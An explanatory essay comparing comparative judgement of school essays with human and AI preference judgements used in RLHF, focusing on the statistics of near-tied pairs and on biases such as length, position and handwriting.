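# What comparative essay grading teaches about preference data on nearly equal model responses

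## How essays and model responses are ranked by comparing pairs

In comparative judgement, judges repeatedly say which of two pieces of work is better, and a statistical model turns their answers into scores. Schools and exam boards use it mostly to assess writing. Companies that build chatbots collect the same sort of answer for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between two responses and training pushes the model towards the sort of response they chose.

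People who compare essays and people who compare model responses both see pairs that are almost equal. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) gives an invented example of two students' scripts with scores of 1.65 and 1.54, so close that a judge would pick the higher one only 53% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) prints two real chatbot responses to a request for a 30-word essay on global warming. They match word for word until the very end, where one has "its devastating effects" and the other "climate change's devastating effects". In both cases, a judge who has to choose will still pick one, which raises the question of how useful that judgement is.

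### From pairs to scores

The case for comparing starts from how badly people grade things one at a time. researchED's *Comparative judgement* (2018) quotes a mark scheme in which top-band writing is "compelling" and writing in the band below is "highly engaging". Two teachers who have both studied the scheme can easily disagree about which word fits. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, a post by a company that runs these assessments for schools, makes the point with a game about eight shades of purple. Most players get fewer than half right when they grade each shade on its own, and all of them right when they compare. (A reader objected under the post that teachers have spent years reading essays, while nobody has spent years numbering purples. That seems fair, and the game is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

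An organiser anonymises and scans the scripts and writes a criterion, which can be as short as "the better writing". Judges read two scripts at a time on screen and pick one, with no rubric and usually no training. Several judges take part because experts differ in what they value in an essay. A set of 100 scripts has 4,950 possible pairs, but not all of them need to be compared. Jones and Davies give a rule of thumb of ten comparisons per script, though suggestions range from five to 17. For 100 scripts, that makes 1,000 comparisons, and each script appears 20 times because every comparison involves two scripts. The software picks pairs either at random or adaptively, by matching scripts with similar estimated scores.

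The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores, and the function on the right is the logistic function. Scores are measured in logits, and a pair's quality gap is the difference between the true scores of its two items. Adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. The software usually sets it near the average script.

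| Quality gap (logits) | Better item wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

A near-tie is a pair from the top of this table, with a gap so small that judges choose almost at even odds.

An algorithm works backwards from the results to find the scores. Suppose a script won 14 of its 20 comparisons. The algorithm starts from provisional scores, adds up the 20 winning probabilities that the formula gives for that script, and moves its score up or down until the total is 14. It repeats this for all the scripts until the scores stop changing. Fourteen wins against strong opponents earn a higher score than 14 against weak ones. A script that won all 20 would need an infinite score. To avoid this, the program behind No More Marking's scores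 moves every win count slightly towards the middle, and by default it treats 20 wins out of 20 as 19.7 (Hamilton and Tawn, *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, 2024).

Fitted scores typically have a standard deviation of about 2.5 logits, according to Jones and Davies. If the scores follow a bell curve, two scripts drawn at random lie about 2.8 logits apart on average, and only about one random pair in nine differs by less than 0.5 logits. So in an ordinary school assessment with random pairing, near-ties are a minority and most judgements are fairly easy.

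The American psychometrician Louis Thurstone published "A Law of Comparative Judgment" in 1927. His model used a bell curve. Ernst Zermelo published a version with the logistic function in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same version independently in 1952. In the 1990s, exam researchers, including Alastair Pollitt of Cambridge, used the method to check whether exam standards had drifted. These studies were small because senior examiners had to compare paper scripts from different exams by hand. Scanned scripts and web browsers removed that limit, and in 2012 Pollitt set out an adaptive version meant to reduce the number of comparisons needed. Exam boards still use comparative judgement to link standards between tests, and Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2022) describes early work on moderating coursework with it.

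No More Marking has used the method on nearly three million pieces of school writing since 2017, and has recently added language models as judges. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports an assessment of about 70,000 scripts from 177 British secondary schools, in which teachers made 133,983 decisions. The AI judges agreed with 83% of these decisions, roughly the rate at which teachers agree with one another. Half of the 22,913 disagreements were over scripts no more than 15 points apart, on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700. The company does not say how many of all the pairs were that close, so readers cannot calculate how much more likely the AI judges and teachers were to disagree on close pairs. Only 324 disagreements were over scripts more than 80 points apart.

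### From pairs to a trained model

RLHF usually begins with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. From there the classic sequence, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, lay it out, goes like this:

1. The model produces two or more responses to the same prompt. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, meaning a rule for producing responses.
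2. A person says which response is better.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
4. Developers update the policy so that its responses earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The third step uses the essay formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is the logistic function of $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$, and training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Each essay's score is a separate parameter fitted from its wins and losses, whereas the reward model computes a response's score from its text, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

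Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs that people judged. It makes the same trade-off between reward and drift and uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

### Near-copies, equals and split opinions

Judges can split evenly over a pair for three different reasons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the two items nearly equal scores in each case.

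The texts may be nearly the same, like the two essays on global warming. Jiang and colleagues found more extreme cases, such as two versions of the Qwen model that gave the same nine words when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth. Halpern and colleagues point out that comparisons among near-copies add little new information. Annotators may slightly prefer one phrasing, but that preference rarely reflects the quality the reward model is meant to learn. The reward for a response also depends on which other responses it was compared with, so adding near-copies of one answer can shift the rewards of unrelated answers.

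Near-copies are hard to count. Jiang and colleagues turned responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how closely these matched on a scale where 1 means identical. When one model answered the same open-ended request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked that threshold against pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded it. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two responses say the same thing. Some of the repetition is real, though. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river.

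Two texts can also differ plainly and still be equally good. One response in the data of Jiang and colleagues describes time as a river and another describes it as a tapestry. Many readers would struggle to say which is better, just as two pupils can describe two different towns equally well. The researchers collected 25 human judgements on each of 500 response pairs to study such cases, and on many pairs the judgements were spread widely across the options. Reward models' scores also tracked human ratings less closely on pairs of similar quality. Some of that drop is expected, because any correlation shrinks when the data include only pairs on which human ratings barely vary, so it is hard to tell how much of it reflects a real weakness in the reward models.

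Sometimes each response is better in a different respect, so individual judges have clear preferences but disagree with each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of someone who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses things to consider in 356 words, and the other answers in 53. A reader who wants guidance and a reader who wants an answer will choose differently without either being mistaken.

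Annotators often disagree about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues studied two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which hold about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators on each. Even after excluding pairs on which annotators expressed only ties or slight preferences, they found disagreement about the better response on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases respectively, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. Over three quarters involved factors such as length, technical level or an ambiguous request. These shares are inexact because the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the gap between taste and error is too wide for that to explain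 it.

Essay judges split in the same way, some rewarding a well-developed argument and others full coverage of the content. Extra judgements measure different things depending on the kind of pair. If two responses are nearly identical, another hundred votes mostly measure a preference for a turn of phrase. If they differ but are equally good, the votes increase confidence that neither is better. If judges are split over what they value, the votes measure how many people prefer each response, which a developer may well want to know. All three kinds of pair can produce a 50 to 50 tally, so the tally alone doesn't distinguish them.

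### Why training brings responses together

Jones and Davies say that comparative judgement requires the pieces to vary, because larger differences are easier to judge. Essays from a year group of pupils naturally vary, but a model's responses tend to become more alike after training.

Part of the reason is visible in the mathematics. The policy that best balances reward against drift has a known form, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use to explain the narrowing:

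$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The new probability of a response is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with $\beta$ times its reward, where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty on drift is weaker. Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the better one 62% of the time. When the trained model produces one of the two, it produces the better one 62% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, but more than 99% of the time if $\beta$ is 10. In the latter case, the next pair of samples will probably contain the better response twice.

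Human taste may add to this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes some of the lost variety to typicality bias, annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text to novel text.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the narrowing at each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and estimated how many effectively different responses each batch contained. This number fell from about 3.4 for the starting model to about 1.8 for the final one. On story writing it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, and on school mathematics problems it fell to 1.3. Vocabulary did not narrow, so the trained models' responses expressed much the same content in varied words.

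Most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning. In the line of models trained to reason step by step, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the original diversity in meaning and DPO only another 4%. In the line trained to answer directly, the losses were 38% and 23%. So a policy's responses may already be similar before anyone compares them. Olmo 3's last training stage used rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a sum is right, so these results don't test RLHF with a learned reward model. In a narrower experiment on RLHF, Dierking and colleagues trained a Llama model towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism, and it came to favour that side by default even on topics that were not in its training.

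Karouzos and colleagues measured only variety, and less variety does not strictly imply smaller gaps in quality. Two solutions can match in every step but one and still reach different answers. On the school mathematics problems, though, about 15 of every 16 responses from the trained models were correct, against eight or nine from the starting model, so two samples drawn for comparison will usually tie on correctness. The trained models' stories still differed in what happened, so a judge comparing two of them is more likely to face stories of equal quality, or a choice that depends on taste, than near-copies.

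## Estimate what one comparison of a close pair can tell

A judge's choice between two almost equally good stories is close to a coin toss, but exam researchers have built software that creates such pairs on purpose. Adaptive schemes match items of similar strength because, according to Hamilton and Tawn, each comparison then yields more information. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays with such a system. They wanted to avoid pairing a very good script with a very poor one, because the decision would be obvious and add no information.

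So a near-tie is the best pair to ask about when estimating how far apart two items are, but nearly the worst when finding out which of them is ahead.

### The size of the gap

Let $d$ be the quality gap between items A and B, and $p$ the probability that A wins. If the judge picks A, the logarithm of that answer's probability is $\ln p$, which rises with slope $1-p$ as $d$ grows. If the judge picks B, it is $\ln(1-p)$, with slope $-p$. Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an observation lets one estimate an unknown quantity, is the average of the squared slopes, weighted by how often each answer occurs:

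$$I(d) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

When the slope is steep, the answer's probability depends strongly on $d$, so the answer helps to estimate $d$. The product $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25, when $p$ is one half and the gap is zero. It falls to 0.105 at a gap of 2 logits and 0.045 at a gap of 3. An obvious pair therefore adds only a little information, and Whitehouse and Pollitt were right that closer pairs add more.

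Information from independent answers adds up, and after $n$ comparisons of the same pair the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

*The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, 2022) applies the same formula to an essay's score, summing $p(1-p)$ over all the essay's comparisons.

Suppose judges compare one pair 100 times. If the true gap is 0.1, the standard error is 0.2, and a typical 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5. Zero lies well inside that interval, so the judges still don't know which item is better. If the true gap is 2, the standard error is 0.31, and a typical interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6. The judges can then be sure of the order, even though they have measured the gap less precisely.

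### The number of comparisons that settles the order

To establish the order, the gap must be large compared with its standard error. Requiring $d$ to equal $z$ standard errors, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{z^2}{d^2\,p(1-p)}$$

As the gap shrinks, $p(1-p)$ rises, but never above 0.25, while $d^2$ falls towards zero, so halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

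| Quality gap (logits) | Fisher information per comparison | Comparisons to establish the order | Bits about the direction per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 9 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 65 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.246 | 250 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 1,540 | 0.002 |

The two scripts that Jones and Davies invented, with scores of 1.65 and 1.54, would need about 1,270 comparisons. Their rule of thumb is 1,000 comparisons for a whole set of 100 scripts.

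With these numbers of comparisons, the 95% interval excludes zero only about half the time, because the estimate is on average exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero. The majority vote picks the right item about 97.5% of the time when the gap is small. An organiser who wants an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero needs about twice as many comparisons, or roughly 3,150 at a gap of 0.1.

Stopping early saves many comparisons. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyse a procedure that keeps comparing two items until the odds in favour of one are high enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each win moves the log odds by the size of the gap between the items. With a 5% risk of error, judging can stop at a gap of 2 once one item leads by two wins, which takes at most about 3 comparisons on average. A gap of 0.5 requires a lead of six wins and at most about 25 comparisons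 on average, and a gap of 0.1 requires a lead of 30 wins and at most about 600. That is still a lot of reading for one pair, and the organiser has to know the gap in advance, which is rarely possible.

Comparing the two items with other items as well as with each other doesn't remove the need for many comparisons either. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019) proved in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* that the number of comparisons needed to find an exact ranking still grows with the inverse square of the gaps between neighbours, where a gap is the distance of the winning probability from one half. This holds for any method that doesn't know the gaps beforehand, even if it can rely on the Bradley–Terry model. All these counts also assume that the answers are independent, which they would not be if one judge read the same pair hundreds of times.

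The last column of the table isolates the question of direction. Imagine that an organiser knows two scripts are exactly 0.1 logits apart but has no idea which is ahead. One bit of information would settle the matter. Gu and Xu give the information in a single noisy answer as

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer for someone who already knows which item is better. By this measure an answer at a gap of 2 is worth about 260 times as much as an answer at a gap of 0.1. By Fisher information, the near-tie is worth more than twice as much as the wide pair.

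### Scripts that are close and scripts that only look close

The disagreement mostly disappears once the calculation includes what the organiser already knows. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studied robots that learn people's preferences by asking them to choose between two movements. A popular method picked the question whose answer the robot could predict least well. If a person's preferred speed could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, the robot might ask whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1, which few people could answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical movements gets the highest possible score under this method, even though the answer would give the robot no information.

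They replaced it with information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average of } H(\text{answer} \mid \text{true preferences})$$

The calculation subtracts the uncertainty the robot would still have about the answer if it knew the person's preferences from the uncertainty it has now. For identical options both are one bit, so the difference is zero and they now get the lowest score. Glickman and Jensen (2005), in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, had already paired tournament players by expected information gain, and *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) applied the same principle to preference questions. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, have since combined it with Swiss-tournament pairing, which matches items with similar records, to collect preferences for RLHF.

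Suppose two essay scripts have the same estimated score, each with a standard error of 1 logit. Their true scores could easily differ by a logit or more, and the next comparison gives about 0.22 bits of information. If the standard errors are only 0.1, the scripts are almost certainly close, and the next comparison gives less than 0.004 bits. A rule based on estimated scores would treat these cases alike, because the estimated gap is zero and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 in both. Adaptive pairing is useful for scripts that judges have not yet separated, but much less useful for scripts they have already found to be nearly equal.

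*A Bayesian active learning approach to comparative judgement within education assessment* (Gray, Rahat and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to essay judging. For each pair, the software keeps a probability distribution over how often one essay would beat the other. The distribution starts flat and narrows as judgements come in. For example, after three wins and two losses, the probability that the first essay is better is 66%. The software always picks the pair with the most uncertain distribution, so a pair that has split evenly over many comparisons gets lower priority.

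### Scales, orders and winners

An exam board that reports scores mainly needs to place each script on a scale, and Fisher information is the natural measure of how much a comparison helps with that. Comparing a script with others of similar quality is useful because it locates the script precisely. If two scripts both have accurate scores, it hardly matters that nobody can say which is better.

Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, aim instead for a full ordering, and measure error by the share of all pairs placed in the wrong order. They argue that reducing the uncertainty about every parameter equally wastes comparisons, because some of that uncertainty doesn't affect the order. They multiply $p(1-p)$ by the standard error of the estimated gap and pick the pair with the largest product. This favors pairs of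 items that are similar and poorly measured, because similar items need more precise scores before their order is clear. Their error measure counts a reversed near-tie the same as a reversed pair three logits apart.

Someone who only wants the best items can ignore most near-ties. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) sorts items into groups of fixed sizes, such as the top ten and the rest. Its algorithm stops choosing an item for new comparisons once the item's confidence interval puts it clearly in one group. Items within a group can be tied, as long as there is a real gap at the boundary between groups. However, Bergström and colleagues note that methods for finding the top items can be arbitrarily bad at ordering the others.

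A developer training a chatbot ultimately wants a better policy, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs by their expected effect on the policy that DPO produces, rather than only by the accuracy of the estimated preferences. A reward model shares its parameters across responses, and in *Reviving The Classics* (2025) the information in a pair depends on both $p(1-p)$ and how much the responses' features differ.

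### When the right order is worth the effort

If someone picks the worse of two items, the loss is the gap between them. A random pick from a pair 0.1 logits apart therefore loses 0.05 logits on average. One judgement raises the chance of a correct pick from 50% to 52.5%, which reduces the average loss by 0.0025 logits. For a pair 2 logits apart, one judgement reduces it by 0.76 logits, about 300 times as much.

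Making 1,540 comparisons of the near-tie can gain at most those 0.05 logits. The same number of comparisons would establish the order of about 170 pairs that are 2 logits apart, and gain close to a full logit on each. The worse item in the near-tie is also hardly a bad choice, since 47.5% of judgements would favour it.

This reasoning also suggests choosing questions by how bad it would be to be wrong. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) did this for robots learning which paths people prefer. In simulations, the robots learned faster than with questions chosen by entropy, and the questions were easier to answer. The study did not include real users, and the paper lists a user study as the next step.

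The argument fails when errors don't become less serious as the gap narrows. Grade boundaries are the clearest case, because two nearly equal scripts can receive different grades. Suppose a script's true score is 0.1 logits above a boundary. After 20 comparisons against ideally matched opponents, the standard error of its estimated score is still 0.45, so even if the boundary is exact, the script has about a 41% chance of landing on the wrong side. Ren and colleagues give elections as a similar case, because a few votes can change who wins. Extra comparisons can be worthwhile near a grade boundary, but they should establish which side of the boundary the script is on, since its order relative to a neighbour with the same grade is irrelevant. Gray and colleagues' method helps to find the scripts that need attention, because it calculates each script's probability of having each rank, and from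 that its probability of getting each grade.

Small errors also do more harm when they all point the same way. In preference data, a wrong choice on one prompt may mean a loss of only 0.1 logits, and random errors on different prompts tend to cancel. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose that on each of 10,000 prompts the shorter response is slightly better, but the annotators' taste for length gives the longer one an apparent lead of 0.1 logits. With one judgement per prompt, the longer responses would win about 5,250 times and lose about 4,750 times. That margin is five times the standard error, so a reward model could easily learn to favour length. Training can then amplify the lead if the penalty on drift from the starting model is weak.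 Suppose it is so weak that the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{10r}$, where $r$ is its reward. If the starting model produced both responses equally often, a lead of 0.1 would make the odds $e^{1}$, or 2.7 to 1, in favour of the longer one. The trained model would then produce the longer response 73% of the time that it produced either. More votes from the same annotators would reduce the random error but leave this bias in place.

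## Allow for how judges decide when quality is nearly equal

More votes can average out random mistakes on close pairs, but they can't correct a bias that judges share. Examiners choose less accurately as scripts get closer in quality. It is harder to find out whether their mistakes are random, because most studies check judges against marks or against other judges, who may share the same bias.

### How examiners cope with close scripts

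English exam boards set grade boundaries at meetings where senior examiners read scripts near the likely boundary. The examiners all agree that scripts above a certain mark deserve the higher grade and that scripts below another mark don't. The range in between was only three marks wide for one A-level History paper and six for a Physics paper, which suggests that examiners can distinguish scripts that are only a few marks apart. But they can see the marks while they decide. Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?*, tested examiners' judgments with the marks hidden.

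Six History examiners and five Physics examiners picked the better script from pairs that were two to 16 marks apart, with no ties allowed. No examiner saw a script twice. The examiners' choices matched the order of the marks in 66% of 413 History pairs and 78% of 450 Physics pairs. In Physics, agreement with the marks rose fairly steadily as the gap widened and reached 80% at six marks. In History, it was 44% at two marks and 75% at four, then fell to 60% at 12 and rose to 86% at 16.

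Gill and Bramley call the History pattern inexplicable, though they suggest that unreliable marking of long essays played a part. That could explain the lower overall accuracy in History. If the marks and an examiner each have a 70% chance of ordering a pair correctly, and they err independently, they will agree only 58% of the time. But it doesn't explain why accuracy fell as the gap grew from four to 12 marks, because marks should be more trustworthy when they are further apart. At two marks, the examiners may simply have been guessing, since the 44% accuracy is based on at most 75 comparisons and has a standard error of about six percentage points.

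The examiners also rated their confidence in each choice. In Physics they were right 88% of the time when very confident, 73% when fairly confident and 70% when not confident. According to the fitted model, each extra mark of distance between scripts raised the odds of a correct choice by about 36% when examiners were very confident, but by only 5% when they were not. Some scripts may therefore be hard to compare for reasons other than closeness in marks.

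Van Daal and colleagues (2017), in *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment*, asked judges to rate how hard each comparison felt, from 1 to 7. In two samples, 49 judges compared Flemish students' essays on having children (1,127 comparisons) and on organ donation (870). In a third sample, 13 art teachers made 2,193 comparisons of the originality of work in students' portfolios. About four in five decisions agreed with the final ranking and so counted as accurate.

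Judges found inaccurate decisions harder than accurate ones, by about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations when the essays were an average distance apart in quality. Accurate decisions felt easier as that distance grew, but distance made no reliable difference to how hard inaccurate ones felt. Together, distance and accuracy explained only 9% to 15% of the variation in felt difficulty, so how hard a single decision feels is weak evidence of how close the essays are or whether the judge is right. Not every inaccurate decision is a real mistake, because judges can only guess when two essays are equally good. Van Daal and colleagues leave open the point at which an inaccurate decision counts as an error rather than a guess.

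Gijsen and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with an eye tracker in *The Complexity of Comparative Judgments in Assessing Argumentative Writing*, because pupils widen with mental effort. They analysed data from 16 teachers, who had ten pairs each, after excluding seven others because of equipment and data problems. The essays in each pair were 0.16 to 1.39 logits apart. Teachers agreed with the established ranking 63% of the time, not far below the 67% that the Bradley–Terry model predicts at the average distance of 0.73. When teachers judged accurately, their pupils were only 0.017 standard deviations smaller for each additional standard deviation of distance. Teaching experience seemed to matter far more, since pupils were 0.67 standard deviations smaller with almost ten more years of it. But pupils also shrink with age, which the statistical model doesn't include, so part of this difference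 may be due to age rather than easier judging.

Judges evidently find close pairs harder and partly know when they are unsure, which is one argument for letting them declare a tie. But van Daal et al. and Gijsen et al. both define accuracy as agreement with a ranking that judges produced. If all the judges favoured neat essays, those essays would rank higher, and choosing them would count as accurate.

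### What a small bias does to a smaller gap

A bias adds one term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d + b)}}$$

Here $d$ is the quality gap and $b$ is a fixed bias towards A, in logits, that is unrelated to quality. Suppose A is the better script but B is neater, and judges' preference for neatness shifts the log-odds by 0.3 in B's favour. Then $b = -0.3$.

| Quality gap (logits) | Better item wins, no bias | Bias of 0.3 towards the worse item | Bias of 0.3 towards the better item |
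|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| 1 | 73% | 67% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 50% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 45% | 60% |

When the gap in quality is 2 logits, the bias lowers the better script's chance of winning by about three percentage points. When the gap is 0.1 logits, the same bias makes the worse script more likely to win, because the difference in quality is too small to outweigh it.

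More judges then make the result worse. At a gap of 0.1, a single judge picks the better script 45% of the time, a majority of 11 judges 37%, a majority of 101 judges 16%, and a majority of 1,001 judges less than 0.1%. The standard error still shrinks as judges are added, so the final report would give the wrong order with high confidence.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved this for any feature that sways judges. Ordinary scores estimate quality plus bias, so a pair ends up in the wrong order if the bias against the better item is larger than the quality gap, however many comparisons the judges make. Nobody can detect the error from the comparisons, because taking 0.3 logits off the quality of every neat script and adding 0.3 to the bonus for neatness leaves every predicted probability unchanged. With AI judges, Xu and colleagues found that 26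 times as many comparisons gave no information about how much of a score was quality and how much was bias.

One solution is to show judges the same content in two forms. Because the content is equally good in both, any difference in their scores comes from the form or from chance.

### Handwriting, blank answers and spelling

Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, ran such an experiment with 40 scripts from a Physical Education exam for 16-year-olds. Volunteers copied out scripts to make two versions of each, which differed in one feature that the mark scheme ignores. Ten examiners ranked the scripts in packs of four. Each examiner saw only one version of any script, and none knew about the changes.

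| Change to the script | Average change in score (logits) | Standard error | Rough equivalent in marks (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier handwriting | +0.93 | 0.42 | +5 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | 0.31 | +1 |
| Fewer crossings-out and insertions | +0.19 | 0.65 | +1 |
| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −1.04 | 0.39 | −5 |

A blank and a wrong answer both earn zero marks, yet examiners ranked scripts with blanks lower than scripts with wrong answers (p = 0.026). The effect of handwriting was borderline (p = 0.054), and the study may overstate it because the researchers chose scripts that were hard to read, and illegible writing can hide a correct answer. Still, one examiner admitted that "Sometimes you get put off by kids’ writing".

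Chambers and Cunningham conclude that spelling and messiness had little influence on judges' decisions, but ten scripts per feature are too few to show that. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 1 logit for spelling and from −1.3 to 1.7 for messiness, so either feature could easily bias those decisions by 0.3 logits, enough to reverse the result for a close pair.

Asking judges what they look at isn't enough to establish what influences their decisions. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements?*, note that judges seldom mentioned superficial features, although they did use missing answers to tell scripts apart. But a judge may not notice the influence of neat handwriting, or may prefer not to admit it.

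No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias?* argues that errors and biases cancel out when different teachers judge each script 20 times. This is true only of the part of a bias that differs between teachers. If untidy writing lowers a script's score by 0.6 logits with half the teachers and has no effect on the rest, the average penalty is still about 0.3. The company concedes that some handwriting bias remains. In its trial with AI judges, many of the largest disagreements came from teachers who had marked down bad handwriting, and one changed her mind on a second look. The AI judges work from transcriptions, which teachers can now read too. Using transcriptions seems a better remedy than adding more judgements, because it takes the handwriting out of the comparison.

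### Length and position

RLHF annotators and AI judges read typed text, so the irrelevant features are different. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both people and AI judges. AI judges are also less accurate on close pairs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 often gave two responses the same score when it rated them separately. When it compared such tied pairs directly, it picked the better response 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66% on small gaps to 94% on large ones.

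*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, includes pairs that human annotators called a tie. When the AI judges picked a winner in these pairs, they picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. If the responses in these pairs are equally good, this rate corresponds to a bias of about 0.8 logits towards length. With that bias, a shorter response that was better by 0.5 logits would win only 43% of the time. The real bias may be smaller, since annotators may call a tie when the longer response is very slightly better. The rate at which judges picked the longer response also varied by language, from 54% in Yoruba to 79% in Spanish.

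Stronger models seem less prone to this. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and added wordy clauses with no content to some of them. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, although obvious padding counted against an answer. The estimated bonus for elaboration was 1.78 logits for the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. These estimates are better for comparing judges than as exact sizes, because they depend on elaboration being unrelated to quality, which the researchers ensured in this experiment. A preference for length is an error only where length adds nothing that readers want. In a set of real news summaries, human raters gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length made the AI judge's ranking worse.

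Position is easier to study because an organiser can swap the two responses and ask again. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, created near-ties by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, and found that most AI judges favoured whichever answer came first. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, analysed more than 150,000 judgements by 15 AI judges and found that position bias depended strongly on the quality gap and only weakly on the length of the texts. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found a much weaker link with the quality gap for pairs of research papers. Verdicts stayed the same after a swap only slightly more often when the papers' review scores were further apart.

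It is tempting to infer that AI judges become more biased when quality is close. They need not. Suppose first place is always worth 0.5 logits. Of two equal responses, the one shown first wins 62% of the time. At a gap of 3 logits, the better response wins 92% of the time even from second place, so the same bias hardly shows. For the same reason, good results on easy pairs say little about close ones. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all of the five best answers, which were clearly better than the others. Yet first place was worth about 1.4 logits to both models. (Sonnet judged three sets of answers and Opus only one, so the estimates are rough.)

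Showing every pair in both orders removes most of the effect of position bias. With a quality gap of 0.1 and a position bias of 0.5, the better response wins 65% of the time when shown first and 40% when shown second. The average is 52%, almost the same as with no bias. Swapping the order doesn't correct for length bias, because the same response is longer in both orders. When Xu and colleagues took a majority vote over both orders, the judges identified no more of the best answers than before.

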